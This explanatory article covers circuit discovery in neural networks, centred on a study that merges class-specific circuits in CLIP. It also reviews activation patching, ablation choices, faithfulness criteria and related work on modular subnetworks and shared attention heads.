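# Combining class-specific circuits for zero-shot classification, and what it shows about compositional structure in neural networks

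## What a circuit is and what it means to combine two

In neural network research, a circuit is a small part of a trained network that can reproduce one of the network's behaviours by itself. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained models by inspecting and altering their internal signals. In an image classifier, the obvious behaviour to start with is recognising one kind of object. A part of the network that can recognise zebras by itself is a class circuit for zebras.

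In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of class circuits from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and reported that the merged circuits could classify images of both classes without further training. They took this as a sign that the model is built from separable mechanisms, which one can remove, keep or join with predictable effects, rather than entangled ones, which share components so closely that changing one changes the others. How strongly the result supports that conclusion depends on exactly what they merged.

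### The residual stream and the graph drawn on it

CLIP's image encoder is a vision transformer. It cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between patches, and MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons, which are small ordinary neural networks) process each patch separately. Both add their results to the existing vectors rather than replacing them.

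Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the original embedding of the input plus everything that earlier layers have added. Żukowska and colleagues write one layer's update as

$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + \sum_{h} a_h^{(\ell)} + \sum_m m^{(\ell)},$$

where $r^{(\ell)}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, and the two sums run over the outputs of that layer's heads and MLP blocks.

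Because the stream is a sum, one can separate it into its terms. The input to an MLP block in layer 9, for example, is the sum of one contribution from each earlier head, one from each earlier MLP block and one from the image embedding. The computation graph shows these contributions for the whole model. Its nodes are components, and each component, like the output, has an edge from everything that contributes to its input. These edges often span many layers.

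The number of edges depends on how finely the graph divides the model. Żukowska and colleagues let all the heads in a layer share one input node, which divides the number of edges by roughly the number of heads per layer. For a model with twelve layers of twelve heads, counting the remaining pairs gives about 2,000 edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a finer graph, with 32,000 edges, for GPT-2 Small, a language model with the same numbers of layers and heads. In the coarser graph, an edge into an attention layer feeds all of its heads or none of them, so no circuit can contain a connection to one head alone.

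Two components can add to the stream without interfering with each other if they use different directions in it. But the stream has too few dimensions for every component to have its own direction. Elhage and colleagues point out that by layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. So two merged circuits may still interfere with each other even if they have no edges in common.

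### Nodes, edges and weights

Researchers use the word "circuit" for selections of different kinds of network parts. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) selected nodes, in this case 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that together complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) selected far smaller nodes, the activations of individual neurons. Żukowska and colleagues select edges, so a circuit can include what a head sends to one later block but exclude what it sends to another. Older pruning methods select weights, the individual trained parameters, and set the rest to zero for every input.

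In each case, one can write the circuit as a mask, a list of ones and zeros over a fixed set of elements, and a union keeps every element that has a one in either mask. Merging two sets of nodes also brings in every connection between them, including connections from a node of one circuit to a node of the other that neither circuit had. Merging two sets of edges adds no such connections, but it can create new paths. If one circuit contains the edge from p to q and the other contains the edge from q to s, only the union contains the whole path from p to s.

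In both node and edge circuits, patching normally swaps a component's entire output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that this implicitly assumes different functions sit in different sets of neurons. If two functions occupied different directions within one head's output, this method would treat them as one shared part.

### Activation patching

To find out which edges a behaviour needs, researchers compare runs of the model on two inputs. The clean input contains the thing of interest, such as a zebra in a photograph. To make the corrupted input, one program cuts the zebra out of the same photograph and a second fills the hole with plausible background.

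1. Run the model on the corrupted image and store what every component adds to the stream.
2. Run it on the clean image and record the score for "zebra".
3. Run it on the clean image again, but let a chosen edge carry the stored, zebra-free signal.
4. Compare the two scores. If the zebra score has dropped, that edge was carrying something the model needed.

This technique is called activation patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) lists other names for it, including interchange interventions, causal mediation analysis and causal tracing.

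Conmy and colleagues developed a search procedure called ACDC, which starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output, testing the removal of one edge at a time. It permanently removes an edge if doing so worsens the match with the full model's predictions by less than a threshold. Each trial measures the damage added to that of all earlier removals, so the order of trials can affect the result, as it did in one of their cases. Żukowska and colleagues adapted the procedure to images, measuring damage by the change in the target class's raw score.

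What a component receives when only a circuit is active follows directly. Let $x$ be the clean image and $\tilde{x}$ the corrupted one, let $r_u$ be the contribution of sender $u$, and let the indicator $i_e$ be 1 if the edge $e$ from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. The patched input to $v$ is

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u} \big( i_e\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_e)\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \big).$$

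The network runs as usual on the zebra when every indicator is 1, and on the empty background when every indicator is 0. A circuit has some indicators at 1 and the rest at 0.

The sensible reading of $r_u(x)$ is the output that $u$ computes from its own patched input, because Żukowska and colleagues build on the procedure of Conmy and colleagues, which overwrites only the missing edges and recomputes everything else. The output of a sender inside the circuit therefore reflects the edges cut before it. If $r_u(x)$ instead meant what $u$ contributes when the whole network processes the clean image, cutting edges upstream would not change any sender's output, and only the edges that end at the network's output would matter. Recomputing also means that receivers no longer share a single stream, since each gets its own mixture of signals. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024)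 therefore keeps all earlier outputs in a list and adds them up separately for each receiver.

Ablation means replacing a signal so that it carries no task information, and the zebra-free photograph is one source of replacements. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of inputs. Wang and colleagues preferred it because later components may depend on a typical value, and because zeros gave them noisy results. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the information that a name is present but removes which name it is. Interchange ablation uses the component's value from another input, such as the paired image, and its defenders argue that zeros and averages push the model into states it never reaches naturally. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses optimal ablation, in which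 one replacement vector per component is learned through training.

The choice of replacement values affects which circuit is found, so describing a circuit means specifying both its elements and what happens to the rest of the network. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known algorithms, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC recovered them perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did badly when it used activations from corrupted inputs. Mondorf and colleagues found notably different neurons for the same task when they used mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

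### Faithful, minimal, complete

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, and most later work uses some version of them.

Faithfulness is how well the model keeps its original behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues measured performance by how far the score of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one. The full model's average, $F(M)$, was 3.56, and the circuit's, $F(C)$, gave a gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ of 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the full model's performance. Żukowska and colleagues use classification accuracy and require only that it fall by no more than a small tolerance. They compute a class circuit's accuracy on images of that class that the full model classified correctly. This tests whether a zebra circuit still recognises zebras, but not whether it would also label a church "zebra".

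A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary elements. Removing elements one at a time is not a reliable test of this, because when the network has backups, losing any one of them changes little. Wang and colleagues therefore use a weaker criterion: for every node $v$ in the circuit, there must be some set $K$ of other nodes such that removing $v$ makes a real difference once $K$ is gone. Every head in their circuit passed, with effects of at least 1% of the original score.

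Completeness is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose a model contains two identical, separate sub-circuits and answers correctly if either works. One alone is perfectly faithful but leaves out the other. Wang and colleagues therefore require the circuit $C$ and the model $M$ to perform similarly when any subset $K$ of the circuit is removed from both, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small. When they knocked out all the heads that copy the right name to the output in the model they studied, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A cruder circuit without these backup heads was about as faithful as their final circuit, which includes them. Even the final circuit failed the hardest version of the test, in which a greedy search for bad choices of $K$ found a discrepancy of 87% of the original score.

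This criterion matters most when merging circuits. If a search stops after finding one of two redundant routes, an edge missing from the zebra circuit may still be one the model uses for zebras. Edges that seem exclusive to one class may therefore be shared with others.

### Taking the union

Let circuits A and B have indicators $i^A_e$ and $i^B_e$. The union keeps an edge if either circuit does, so its indicator is the larger of the two:

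$$i^{A \cup B}_e = \max(i^A_e, i^B_e).$$

The patched input to $v$ is the same sum as before, with this new indicator replacing $i_e$. Edges in A or B carry signals from the clean image, and all other edges carry signals from the corrupted version.

The scores of A and B alone do not determine the score of their union, so we have to run the union to measure it. If the senders' outputs stayed fixed, a component's input in the union would equal its input in A plus its input in B, minus its input in a circuit made of the shared edges alone. But heads and MLP blocks are nonlinear, and in the union many of them receive a mixture that they received in neither circuit. Their outputs change, which changes the inputs to later components.

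Adding edges does not always help, either. Wang and colleagues found two attention heads that reduce the model's preference for the correct name. When they replaced these heads' signals with signals from an unrelated sentence, that preference increased. A circuit without such heads could well perform worse after merging with one that has them. Interference occurs when elements of one circuit lower the performance of another in this way.

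Suppose circuits A and B have 1,000 edges each and share 750. Their union has 1,000 + 1,000 − 750 = 1,250 edges, of which 250 belong only to A and 250 only to B. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in the union, here 750 / 1,250 = 0.6. It ranges from 0 for circuits with no edges in common to 1 for identical circuits. Merging B into A changes A rather little, because A already contains three quarters of B's edges.

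The Jaccard similarity expected by chance depends on the size of the graph. Two circuits of 1,000 edges drawn at random from a graph of 2,000 edges would share about 500 and have a similarity of 0.33, while two drawn from a graph of 20,000 would share about 50 and score below 0.03. A value of 0.6 is well above chance in both graphs, but far more so in the larger one. Unequal circuit sizes also limit the score, even when one circuit contains the other. A circuit of 200 edges that lies wholly inside one of 1,000 scores only 0.2. For this reason, Mondorf and colleagues also report the intersection divided by the size of the smaller circuit, which is 1.0 in that case and 0.75 for A and B.

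Overlap also counts every element equally, regardless of its importance. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that, on the name-completion task of Wang and colleagues, a fast approximate search method eventually produced a circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes people had identified by hand but had 0% faithfulness. Missing a few crucial connections can make a circuit fail, so a high Jaccard similarity does not show that two circuits do the same thing.

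Even the union of two circuits depends on the type of ablation. With paired images, the replacement activations come from the corrupted copy of the image being tested, so merging A with B gives the same result as merging B with A. With mean ablation, each circuit has its own table of averages, and merging two circuits requires choosing which table to use. Mondorf and colleagues keep the first circuit's table, so their union depends on the order of the circuits.

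### Three things called "zero-shot"

Żukowska and colleagues call the test of their merged circuits zero-shot because they neither trained anything nor searched for a new circuit for the two-class task. Only the pairing of classes was new, since the search for each class circuit had already used images of that class.

CLIP is also a zero-shot classifier in a different sense, because it can classify with a new list of labels without further training. Most image classifiers end in a layer trained on a fixed list of labels. CLIP instead turns the image into one vector and each label's text into another, and the class score is the dot product of the two. This final step from internal signals to class scores is the readout. Both senses of zero-shot apply in the CLIP experiment, where an untrained merger feeds a readout made from a table of text vectors. That table already contains an entry for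 each class, regardless of what happens to the circuits.

The oldest of the three uses concerns classes that a learner has never seen. In its compositional form, the unseen class is a combination. *Task-Driven Modular Networks for Zero-Shot Compositional Learning* (Purushwalkam, Nickel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of recognising a wet dog after training on cute dogs, cute cats and wet cats. One of its datasets has 245 objects and 115 attributes, which make 28,175 possible pairs. The training set covers 1,262 of them, and the test set includes 400 pairs from training and 400 new ones.

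*Neural Algebra of Classifiers* (Santa Cruz, Fernando and colleagues, 2018) builds classifiers for expressions such as "red or blue socks without holes" from classifiers for the single terms. Negation flips the sign of a classifier's weights, AND is a neural network trained on up to about 3,000 example expressions, and OR is derived from AND and NOT by a rule of logic. A circuit union resembles this OR, but its combining rule is fixed in advance and needs no training. The union of a zebra circuit and a church circuit also ought to distinguish zebras from churches, whereas an OR classifier accepts any image that shows either.

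### Compositional behaviour and compositional structure

"Compositional" can also describe either behavior or structure. A system behaves compositionally if it handles new combinations of familiar elements, such as the wet dog. It has compositional structure if it contains parts, each with its own function, that combine to do the larger job. Mondorf and colleagues ask about structure, specifically whether language models implement reusable functions in subnetworks that can be composed.

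Systems with very different internal structures can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. A program that names coloured shapes might have one routine for colour and another for shape. A dense network in which every weight contributes a little to both could give the same answers, even for new combinations. Purushwalkam and colleagues tested a similar contrast, though with a different aim. They built a system of small modules that a second network connects afresh for each object–attribute pair. They compared it on unseen pairs with other systems, including one that has no modules and passes the words through one ordinary network and the image through another. The modular system did best, so modules can help, but when the test also counted familiar pairs, naive baselines did as well as or better than the more elaborate earlier methods. Nobody could tell from the scores alone which systems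 had separate parts; Purushwalkam and colleagues knew because they had built them.

A trained network has no blueprint, so evidence about how it is organised has to come from interventions. Researchers can measure specialisation, meaning that different functions use different parts, and reuse, meaning that one function uses the same part wherever that function is needed. Merging circuits is also an intervention, but its score measures behaviour, and the full CLIP model can already tell zebras from churches whether or not its internal mechanisms are separable. A merged circuit could score well because two distinct mechanisms work side by side, or because the union restores enough of one common mechanism for the model to work roughly as it did before.

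## Unions of class circuits in CLIP

*Seeing Through Circuits* is mostly about finding circuits. Żukowska and colleagues present a search method for vision transformers, measure how small its circuits are, and use some of them to make CLIP harder to fool. The test of merging circuits takes up part of an appendix and one sentence of the discussion. The paper came out as a preprint in April 2026, and the Max Planck Institute's publication list still had it only as a preprint in late May.

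### How Vi-CD finds a class circuit

Żukowska and colleagues named their search method, an adaptation of ACDC to images, Vi-CD, for Visual Circuit Discovery. The pairs of photographs with and without the object come from ForAug, a dataset built on ImageNet, which is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Each search uses 128 correctly classified photographs of one class.

The object-free copy keeps the original background, so an edge that carries information only about the water around a fish carries nearly the same signal in both runs. Replacing one with the other changes little, so the search drops the edge. Żukowska and colleagues intend this because they want circuits that respond to the object rather than its usual surroundings.

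Żukowska and colleagues call the change in the class's raw score the target logit difference, and Vi-CD drops an edge if this difference is below a threshold. One sentence in the appendix states the rule backwards, which must be a slip, since a search that dropped the most important edges would be unlikely to find working circuits. The shared input nodes keep the number of edges to test at about 2,000, but each test requires running the model again.

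Żukowska and colleagues set the threshold separately for each class, aiming for the smallest circuit that keeps more than 80% of the model's performance. The thresholds run from about 0.0005 to 0.001 for CLIP, and from about 0.016 to 0.07 for their second model, an ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels. They probably differ because the two models' scores are on different scales. CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), scores a label by the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the label's vector. This similarity cannot exceed 1 before rescaling, whereas an ordinary classifier's scores have no upper limit.

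Vi-CD measures an edge's effect only on the target logit, the score for the circuit's own class, so it can discard edges that matter once circuits are merged. ACDC instead compares all of the model's predictions, using Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose an edge's only effect on photographs of fish is to lower the score for "church". Removing it doesn't change the fish score, so Vi-CD discards it, although the church score may then rise above the fish score. The accuracy check at the end of the search would detect this if it happened often in the fish circuit alone, but not if it happened only after merging with a church circuit.

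### Comparison with faster methods

Żukowska and colleagues compare Vi-CD with two methods that estimate the importance of edges instead of testing each one. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the effect of swapping the signal from sender $u$ to receiver $v$ by

$$\Delta_{u \to v} \approx \big( r_u(\tilde{x}) - r_u(x) \big) \cdot \nabla_{\mathrm{in}_v} s(x).$$

The first factor is the difference between the corrupted and the clean signal. The second is the gradient of the class score $s$ with respect to the receiver's input, which measures how fast the score changes with that input. One gradient calculation covers every edge, so EAP needs far less computation than patching the edges in turn. But the estimate treats the score as changing linearly between the two signals. A variant called EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points along the way.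 Żukowska and colleagues ran it with 3, 5 and 10 points and found only marginal differences.

On the ordinary vision transformer, Vi-CD's circuits reached near-perfect accuracy on their own class with fewer than 10% of the edges (about 200). EAP did little better than random pruning. EAP-IG was the strongest competitor, but Żukowska and colleagues report that its circuits needed roughly ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy. That would be most of the graph, unless Vi-CD's circuits were much smaller than 10%. Similarly, in CLIP, the faster methods' circuits had low accuracy until they included a much larger share of the edges.

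Vi-CD's advantage probably comes partly from testing each edge after its earlier removals have taken effect, whereas EAP scores every edge in the intact model. Vi-CD can therefore detect when an edge has become essential because its backup was removed. The circuits' small size also makes the union test more informative. If each class circuit contained most of the graph, the union of two would be close to the full model and would be expected to succeed.

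Earlier work on vision models mostly built circuits from neurons or channels. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) specify a visual concept with a few example images and trace which neurons' activations depend on one another across layers. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) starts from one query image and extracts many circuits, each for a concept relevant to that image. One of its illustrations merges 20 circuits from one image in ResNet50, a convolutional network. Those circuits describe the concepts in an image, whereas a class circuit in Vi-CD has to make the whole model output one label for 128 different images. Żukowska and colleagues object that neuron circuits show which components matter but not how information travels between them.

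### The union test

For the union test, Żukowska and colleagues used Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes chosen because models classify them easily. The classes are tench (a freshwater fish), English springer spaniel, cassette player, chain saw, church, French horn, garbage truck, gas pump, golf ball and parachute. They searched for 20 circuits per class in CLIP, using a new sample of 128 images for each, and kept only those with more than 80% accuracy on their own class.

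Żukowska and colleagues formed eight unions for each of the 45 possible pairs of ten classes, 360 in all, and tested each union on images from its two classes. If each class had 20 usable circuits, each pair would have 400 possible unions, so eight is a small sample. The researchers do not report in the appendix how they chose the eight or how many circuits passed the accuracy filter.

When a union of the church and tench circuits processes a photograph of a church, the edges of both circuits carry signals from it. The search selected the church edges using pictures of churches, but it selected the tench edges using only pictures of tench. If the tench edges raise the tench score whenever any object is present, the union may classify the church as a tench. The classification is correct only if the church score is still the highest after the tench edges are added.

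This makes the union test stricter in one respect than the test each class circuit has already passed. A circuit that classified every image as a tench would score 100% on tench photographs. If it were merged with a circuit that classified every image as a church, the union could not do well on both classes, because each image has only one correct label.

Żukowska and colleagues used random sets of edges of similar size as a baseline. If the unions do much better than these, their success depends on which edges they contain, not just how many. The unions' accuracies are shown in a plot, but the text gives no figures for the unions or the random sets. The paper describes the outcome in words only in the discussion, which says that the unions "support zero-shot binary classification without additional training".

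### Two labels or a thousand

Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how many labels the model had to choose from. Guessing is right 50% of the time with two labels but only 0.1% of the time with all 1,000 ImageNet labels, so 60% accuracy would be poor in the first case and impressive in the second.

Żukowska and colleagues do not state in the appendix whether they tested the unions with two candidate labels or all 1,000 ImageNet labels. They describe a "two-class task" and hope for a "binary-classifier circuit", which suggests two labels. That would also fit the usual practice with CLIP, since *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* uses the class names of each dataset as the candidates. But in their general description of the experiments, Żukowska and colleagues say that they classify with a ready-made table of text vectors for ImageNet, and they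 specify the full table of 1,000 for another experiment on the same pairs. It is therefore more likely that they used the full table for the unions too.

For any given union, the two-label accuracy is at least as high as the 1,000-label accuracy, because if "English springer" scores higher than the other 999 labels, it also scores higher than "church". A union that misclassifies the springer as a Welsh springer spaniel, another ImageNet class, fails with 1,000 labels but may still pass with two. The background might also help with two labels, since the object-free signals still contain the photograph's scenery, and sky is more common behind parachutes than behind cassette players. Random edge sets receive the same scenery, so their accuracy would give some idea of how much it contributes.

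### Circuits mined for a pair of classes

Żukowska and colleagues also ran Vi-CD on mixed batches, half from one class and half from the other, to find a circuit for both classes without merging two finished circuits. They did this eight times per pair, with different random seeds, using the full table of 1,000 labels and a threshold of 0.0004.

Żukowska and colleagues then pooled the edges of all the circuits that the repeated searches had found for each class. They sorted the edges of each pair circuit by whether they appeared in the pool for class A only, class B only, both classes, or neither. Edges in both pools were the largest group for every pair. They conclude that telling two classes apart "reuses the same underlying computational pathways" as recognising each one.

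Two features of the method push the count in this direction. The first is that it pools edges across searches. An edge found in only one search in ten has a probability of $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, of appearing at least once in 20 searches. The pools are therefore larger than any single circuit, and an edge can be in both without being typical of either class.

The mixed batch also matters, at least if Vi-CD averages the change in score over all the images, as such searches normally do. Suppose removing an edge lowers the tench score by 0.0006 on tench photographs and changes nothing on church photographs. Over a batch of tench alone, the average change is 0.0006, which is above the lowest threshold that Żukowska and colleagues used for a class in CLIP. Over a mixed batch, it is 0.0003, which is below the threshold for pairs, so the search removes the edge. Either search would keep an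 edge that lowers each class's score by 0.0006 on that class's photographs. A search on mixed batches therefore favours edges that serve both classes, even where edges specific to one class exist. The counts alone don't show how far the shared edges amount to a common mechanism.

These pair circuits would be a natural benchmark for the unions, because the search that finds them optimises directly for the two-class task. The text compares the edges of the pair circuits with those of the pools, but it does not compare the accuracy of the pair circuits with that of the unions.

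### Which classes overlap most

Among a wider range of classes, circuits overlap more when they recognise similar things. In CLIP, the circuit for Pembroke corgis shares substantially more edges with the circuit for Cardigan corgis, a closely related breed, than with the circuits for revolvers or tench. The revolver circuit is most similar to those for rifles and assault rifles, and has little in common with those for animals. Żukowska and colleagues measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity and show the results as distributions.

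Repeating the comparison on "core edges", which appear in every repeated search for a class, removes edges that a single search may have picked up by chance. This matters because two searches for the same class find different circuits, with similarities of only 0.6 to 0.8. Dog breeds again formed a block of high overlap when only core edges were compared.

Merging the circuits for the two corgi breeds therefore adds few edges to either, while merging a corgi circuit with the revolver circuit adds many. The corgis would also be harder to tell apart, because their union has few class-specific edges. But neither corgi is among the ten Imagenette classes. The only dog is the springer spaniel, and most of the other classes are man-made objects that look nothing alike, so the union test covers pairs that the full model distinguishes easily and whose circuits, going by the general pattern, should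 overlap comparatively little.

Overlap between circuits can be desirable. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compares the circuits of neurons that CLIP's image encoder uses for the same class in different styles, such as dogs in photographs and dogs in quick sketches. Its hypothesis is that CLIP generalises poorly when it processes a style through circuits that other styles don't share. A separate circuit for sketches might work for classes that CLIP has seen as sketches, but it would fail on a class that CLIP knows only from photographs, because it would not use anything learned from the photographs. On this account, a model with completely separate circuits could be easy to decompose and still handle new combinations of style and class badly.

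### What Żukowska and colleagues conclude

The paper expects circuits to be compositional. Merging the circuits of two classes should give a circuit that combines their functions and, ideally, can distinguish the two classes. The paper takes the union test as evidence of this, "suggesting that the model organizes computation into separable mechanisms rather than entangled representations". The wording is cautious, and neither the abstract nor the conclusion repeats the claim. Elsewhere, the paper stresses reuse, both between related classes and between the pair circuits and the class circuits.

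Żukowska and colleagues' better documented evidence for separability comes from suppressing circuits. In a typographic attack, a misleading word written on an image makes CLIP classify the image by the word instead of the object. They searched for the circuits behind this behaviour and estimated the direction in which added text shifts each component's output. They then subtracted these directions while the model ran. With large text, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%.

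A related experiment compared circuit edges with random edges. It used RoCOCO, a benchmark for matching images with captions, which inserts words for dangerous objects into captions and measures how often a model wrongly retrieves one of these captions for a harmless image. CLIP did so 11.68% of the time. Suppressing weapon-related directions along the edges of the rifle, revolver or assault rifle circuit reduced this to about 5%, and doing the same along equally large random sets of edges reduced it to about 9%. The choice of edges therefore mattered, but random edges produced a substantial part of the reduction. These results suggest that one can weaken a function without much damage to others. They are not direct evidence about merging, where the risk is that two functions interfere with each other when both are active.

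For the unions themselves, the appendix describes a comparison with random edges and, for the pair circuits, a comparison of edges with the pooled class circuits. It describes no test of the following:

- one class circuit by itself on images of both classes
- the edges that two class circuits share, without the rest
- a union in which one of the two circuits belongs to a third, irrelevant class
- unions and pair circuits side by side on accuracy
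- unions of closely related classes, or of more than two classes
- unions in the ordinary vision transformer, for which they had also found class circuits
- unions under zero or mean ablation instead of object-free copies

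## The view that networks contain separable, reusable parts

If CLIP contains one part for zebras and another for churches, each part should work by itself. Removing one should damage its own function and leave the others mostly intact. Two joined parts should be able to do something that neither could do alone. The CLIP union test addresses only this last prediction, but experiments on other networks cover all three.

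Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, point out that if a model handled each task in a way unique to that task, having a circuit for every task would leave researchers no better off than having the whole model. If the same parts recur across tasks, a limited number of them could explain a great deal of the model's behavior. Some methods rely directly on parts being separable and reusable, because they merge dozens of circuits or split a classifier into one module per class.

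### Keeping a subroutine and cutting it out

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, trained networks on tasks that combine two simple judgements. The network receives four images of shapes and must pick the odd one out. In one task, three of the images show a shape that is inside another shape and also touches it, while the fourth breaks this rule. A network could compute "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or it could match each image against a learned template that has both properties. Lepori and colleagues call a network structurally compositional if it computes each judgement, or subroutine, in its own subnetwork.

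They added a third property, the number of shapes, which gave three image tasks with two subroutines each. They also built similar tasks from sentences for BERT-Small, a four-layer language model. In these tasks, the odd sentence has a grammatical mismatch, such as a plural subject with a singular verb, and each subroutine checks whether one of the two words is singular or plural.

To find a subnetwork, Lepori and colleagues froze the trained weights $w$ and gave each weight an adjustable number $s_i$. They then minimised

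$$L\big(w \odot \sigma(\beta s)\big) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\beta s_i),$$

where $L$ is the error on a task that needs only one subroutine, and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its own factor. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps these factors between 0 and 1, and the second term penalises keeping many weights. As $\beta$ grows during the search, the factors move towards 0 or 1, and in the end each weight is either in the subnetwork or out of it. This method is called continuous sparsification.

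They tested each subnetwork alone, and also tested the rest of the network with that subnetwork's weights set to zero. For the "inside" subnetwork, they used two sets of examples. In the first, the odd image shows touching shapes with neither inside the other, so only the "inside" judgement can identify it. In the second, the odd image shows one shape inside the other but not touching it, so only the "touching" judgement helps. The subnetwork alone should do better on the first set, and the rest of the network should do better on the second. If the network computes both judgements with the same weights, neither test should show a difference between the sets.

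The removal test provides most of the evidence. Lepori and colleagues also trained masks on networks with random weights and still found subnetworks that did better on the intended subroutine than on the other. Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so a mask can create an ability that the network never had. But when they removed these subnetworks from a random ResNet50, a convolutional network, accuracy fell to chance on both sets of examples. In a random BERT-Small, the difference between the two sets was often the reverse of what separable parts would produce.

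The trained networks did better, though not on every test. Lepori and colleagues report statistics for 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine, covering ResNet50, a wider version of it and BERT-Small. In all 16, the subnetwork alone was significantly better at its own subroutine. After the subnetwork was removed, the difference between the two sets of examples was significant at the 5% level in only eight combinations: three of six for ResNet50, two of six for the wider network and three of four for BERT-Small.

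In ResNet50, the removal test worked for both subroutines when the task combined "inside" with number. When the task combined number with touching, the test worked only for touching. When the task combined "inside" with touching, the test worked for neither, and the results did not differ significantly from those of random networks.

Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network trained on number and touching handles touching in a small, modular subnetwork and handles number more diffusely. Their size figures fit this poorly. In two of the three ResNet50 models for this task, the touching subnetworks have between 6 and 8.2 million weights, while the number subnetworks have fewer than 0.7 million. Size therefore probably does not explain why the touching subnetwork is easier to remove cleanly.

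The overlap between masks gives some independent support for specialisation. In one ResNet50 trained on "inside" and number, three searches for "inside" found almost the same weights, with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.96 in every layer. Three searches for number agreed much less, at 0.13 to 0.52. The weights common to all three "inside" searches had a similarity of only 0.03 to 0.32 with those common to all three number searches, and in every layer this was lower than the agreement within either subroutine.

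When Lepori and colleagues started from a BERT-Small pretrained on general text, removing a subnetwork gave the expected pattern more reliably, and results varied less between searches. In one of these models, about 8,500 of 12.8 million weights were enough to determine whether the subject was singular or plural. They found no such benefit from pretraining ResNet50, but the comparison is uneven because that pretraining used images from the same three tasks, which did little to encourage more general learning.

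These results may not transfer directly to CLIP, for two reasons. The vision transformers that Lepori and colleagues tried did not learn the image tasks well enough to include, so all of their image evidence comes from convolutional networks. For each mask search, they also chose from 24 combinations of settings based on removal-test results on validation data, and they reused those settings for the random networks instead of tuning them separately. The experiment therefore supports the claim that one can find a separable subnetwork for some subroutines, but it is weaker evidence about how the whole network is organised.

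*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) questions whether the subnetworks found with learned masks match the mechanisms the model actually uses. If a weight plays no part in a function, removing half of it should be as harmless as removing all of it. But methods that learn a mask and then use it as the ablation train the subnetwork to work only when everything else is fully off. The paper considers it very unlikely that such masks would survive a deliberately chosen partial ablation.

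### The same attention heads in two tasks

Merullo and colleagues patched attention heads one at a time instead of using learned masks. They compared two tasks in GPT2-Medium, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small. The first was the name-completion task of Wang and colleagues. In the second, the model reads, for example, that a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter are on a table, and has to give the pencil's colour.

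The model solves both tasks in similar steps. Some heads detect that a word has appeared twice, and "mover heads" near the end copy an answer from the text. The middle step differs. In the name task, "inhibition heads" steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, "content gatherer heads" pass on which object the question is about.

Among the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 were the same. Three inhibition heads and one "negative mover head", which lowers the score of whatever word it attends to, belonged only to the name circuit, and three content gatherers belonged only to the colour circuit. The circuits therefore shared 25 of their 32 distinct heads, a Jaccard similarity of 78%. Merging the colour circuit into the name circuit would add only three heads to its 29.

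Merullo and colleagues also tested directly whether these heads do the same job in both tasks. GPT2-Medium's output was always one of the three colours offered, but it was the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but attended to right and wrong colours alike. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

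The size of this increase is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used their knowledge of which colours were wrong when they changed the heads. Changing the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, which is unsurprising because this head directly lowers the scores of the words it attends to. Changing only the inhibition heads was more informative. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the later mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. Given a suitable input, the inhibition heads performed their known function in a different task.

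The overlap between circuits also seems to depend on what the components do. Merullo and colleagues found that only four of the 18 components in the circuit for choosing a later year also belonged to the colour circuit. The circuit for naming capital cities shared four of its 16 components with both the name and the colour circuits. These four were all mover heads, which makes sense because the model has to copy out a capital at the end, while the earlier steps have little in common with the other tasks.

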